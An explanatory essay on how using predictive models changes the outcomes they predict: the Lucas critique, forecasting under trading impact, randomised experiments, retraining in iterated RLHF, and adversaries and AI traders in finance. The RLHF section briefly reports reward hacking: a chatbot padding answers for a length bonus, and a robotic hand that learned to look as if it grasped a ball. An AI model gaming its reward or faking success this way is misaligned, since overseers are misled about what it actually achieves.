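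A stable model can still be harmful. Mindful Modeler's *You Can Break A Predictive Model By Using It* describes a rent index that landlords must follow, which becomes more accurate because its predictions set the rents. In the earlier transplant example, where doctors withhold treatment because of a low prediction, retraining could settle on a model that accurately predicts deaths it helped to cause.

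### The Lucas critique

Economists met a related problem decades before machine learning. As arpitrage and Imas explain in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, past data seemed to show a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation, the Phillips curve, so policymakers believed they could accept more inflation in return for less unemployment. In the 1970s, oil price shocks raised both inflation and unemployment, and expansionary policy did not reduce unemployment as predicted. The usual explanation is that people came to expect higher inflation and raised their wage demands and prices.

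In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that such failures are to be expected, because a correlation estimated under one policy reflects how people behave under that policy and can change when the policy does. His critique is broader than performative prediction because the shift does not have to come from a prediction. A central bank that changes its rules for any reason can make a forecasting model inaccurate, even if nobody acts on the model's forecasts.

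Lucas's remedy was to model the preferences and constraints behind people's decisions, which should change less than the decisions themselves. This is similar to the search for invariant predictors and has the same weakness. A model that leaves out something people care about may still fail under a new policy.

Modern networks may reduce the problem without removing it. According to Muller, in *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?*, arpitrage and Imas trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on data from a simulated economy. Its error was about a tenth that of traditional statistical models. It also predicted the direction and rough size of responses to policy shocks, but its predictions overshot and oscillated too much. The researchers chose the equations that the simulated economy followed, so the result is limited evidence about how real people would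 respond to a new policy.

### Why past data cannot reveal deployment risk

The Lucas critique explains why a relation may change, but not by how much. Schmitt proves that historical data alone often cannot answer that question. Let A be the action that follows from a forecast, such as the size of a trade, and let g be its effect on the return:

Y = X + gA + ε

If nobody acted on the forecast in the past, A was always zero, and the data follow Y = X + ε whether g is 0 or −1.35. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish between these values.

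The error in use depends on g. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.25 and the model forecasts X itself, so its MSE on past data is 0.25. If traders buy in proportion to the forecast, so that A = X, the MSE becomes g² + 0.25. That is still 0.25 if trading has no effect (g = 0), but 2.07 if g is −1.35.

Choosing the model with the lowest past error can therefore be a mistake. With γ = 1.35, Schmitt compares the accurate forecaster with a cautious one that predicts only a quarter of X. The MSE of a forecaster with weight c is (c − 1)² + 0.25 before anyone acts on its forecasts and (c(1 + k) − 1)² + 0.25 afterwards.

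| Forecaster | MSE on past data | MSE at full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (c = 1) | 0.25 | 2.07 |
| Cautious (c = 0.25) | 0.81 | 0.42 |

When the accurate forecaster predicts a return of 1, it leads to so much trading that the average return falls to −0.35. The cautious forecaster predicts only 0.25 and leads to a quarter as much trading, which lowers the average return from 1 to 0.66. This brings the return closer to its prediction, so its error falls. The two forecasters are equally accurate when k is 0.6, or about 44% adoption, and above that the cautious one is more accurate.

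At full adoption, traders in this example push the price so far that they lose money on average. Arbitrageurs who watched prices would stop sooner, but the simulated ones trade a fixed amount for each forecast. The ranking reverses well before traders overshoot, which happens only when k exceeds 1. Schmitt presents the figures as an illustration, not as evidence about a real market. He also shows that the difference between past and live error is small when a model's actions have little effect on outcomes. That effect depends on how much money or traffic the model controls, not on how complex it is.

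The remedy is to vary the actions at random. If a trader followed the forecast exactly, A would always be proportional to X, and nobody could tell from the live data alone how much of the return came from each. Comparing returns before and after deployment would help only if nothing else had changed. But if the trader adds or subtracts 0.1 from each trade on the toss of a coin, the difference in returns between heads and tails shows the effect of trading. The standard error of the estimate of g is

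sd(ε) / (sd(random part of A) · √n)

With 10,000 trades, this is 0.5/(0.1 × 100) = 0.05, so the estimate would usually be within 0.1 of the true value. That would put the accurate forecaster's MSE at full adoption between about 1.8 and 2.4, enough to show that it is worse than the cautious forecaster.

Experiments with small random trades can still give wrong estimates for large ones. Schmitt notes that the price impact of real trades tends to grow with the square root of their size, so a trade 100 times as large moves the price only ten times as much, while the linear formula predicts 100 times. Experiments can also be unethical. A hospital could measure how alerts affect sepsis outcomes by randomly hiding some alerts, but it could hardly justify this once it had good evidence that the alerts saved lives.

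### Frequent retraining

The contrast with arbitrage is weaker when developers keep retraining a model. In iterated RLHF, they train a new reward model on fresh human judgements of the chatbot's latest answers. If the chatbot starts padding its answers, people can rate them lower, and the reward model's bonus for length shrinks, much as a mispricing shrinks when traders exploit it.

Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit under simplifying assumptions. If the developers divide a total distance d into j equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

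R = d(α − β ln d + β ln j)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, 0.69βd, so each further round helps less than the one before. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it does not remove the effect of ordinary noise in the scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but did not disappear, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

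Retraining also needs someone to recognise the error. An option pays out on a fixed date, which shows what it was worth, but human raters may never find out that an answer they liked was wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More feedback from the same raters would only have reinforced this behaviour.

### Adversaries and trading models

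Adversaries have a strong motive to find a model's errors, as traders do with mispriced assets. Unlike traders, they gain most by keeping the error secret and exploiting it repeatedly. The model's owner learns of the error only if the attacks leave a trace, such as a rise in unpaid loans that sets off a drift detector. Mindful Modeler notes that many companies keep their credit-scoring or search-ranking models secret to make them harder to exploit. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest outsiders to find errors. Paying people who report errors would bring the incentives closer to those of arbitrage, but the owner would still have to correct the model.

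When a model trades in a market, other traders can make money from its errors. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, gives the hypothetical example of a trading system trained during a decades-long fall in interest rates. It learns to hold long-term bonds because this always raised its returns in training, and it keeps holding them when rates rise. Other traders can then sell it bonds that are about to lose value. The losses don't change the system's weights, but they give its owner a quick and expensive warning. A hospital model that makes similar mistakes might run for months before anyone notices.

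Brunnermeier worries that AI traders could also make pricing errors harder to correct. People who trade against a price move need some idea of why it happened. If they cannot understand the models behind it, they cannot tell whether it reflects news or a model's mistake, and they may hesitate to buy after an unexplained fall. Buying is riskier for anyone who might have to sell before the price recovers, as some funds did in August 2007. He adds that the Lucas critique "bites twice" for AI traders. They may adapt to a new policy faster than people do, and economists cannot tell from a network's weights which of its decision rules would stay the same.

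Crowding would depend partly on how the models work. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms coordinated more than language models, whose behaviour varied more. He suggests regulators could require a variety of designs and keep a separate, slower market open for human traders as a fallback.

Brunnermeier calls his ideas speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh these risks. His argument also applies to some kinds of arbitrage more than others. A trader can profit from a gap in put-call parity without knowing why the call option is overpriced, because the combined position pays the same whatever caused the gap. For a share that only looks cheap, the reason for the low price matters a great deal, so models that nobody understands could discourage this kind of arbitrage the most.
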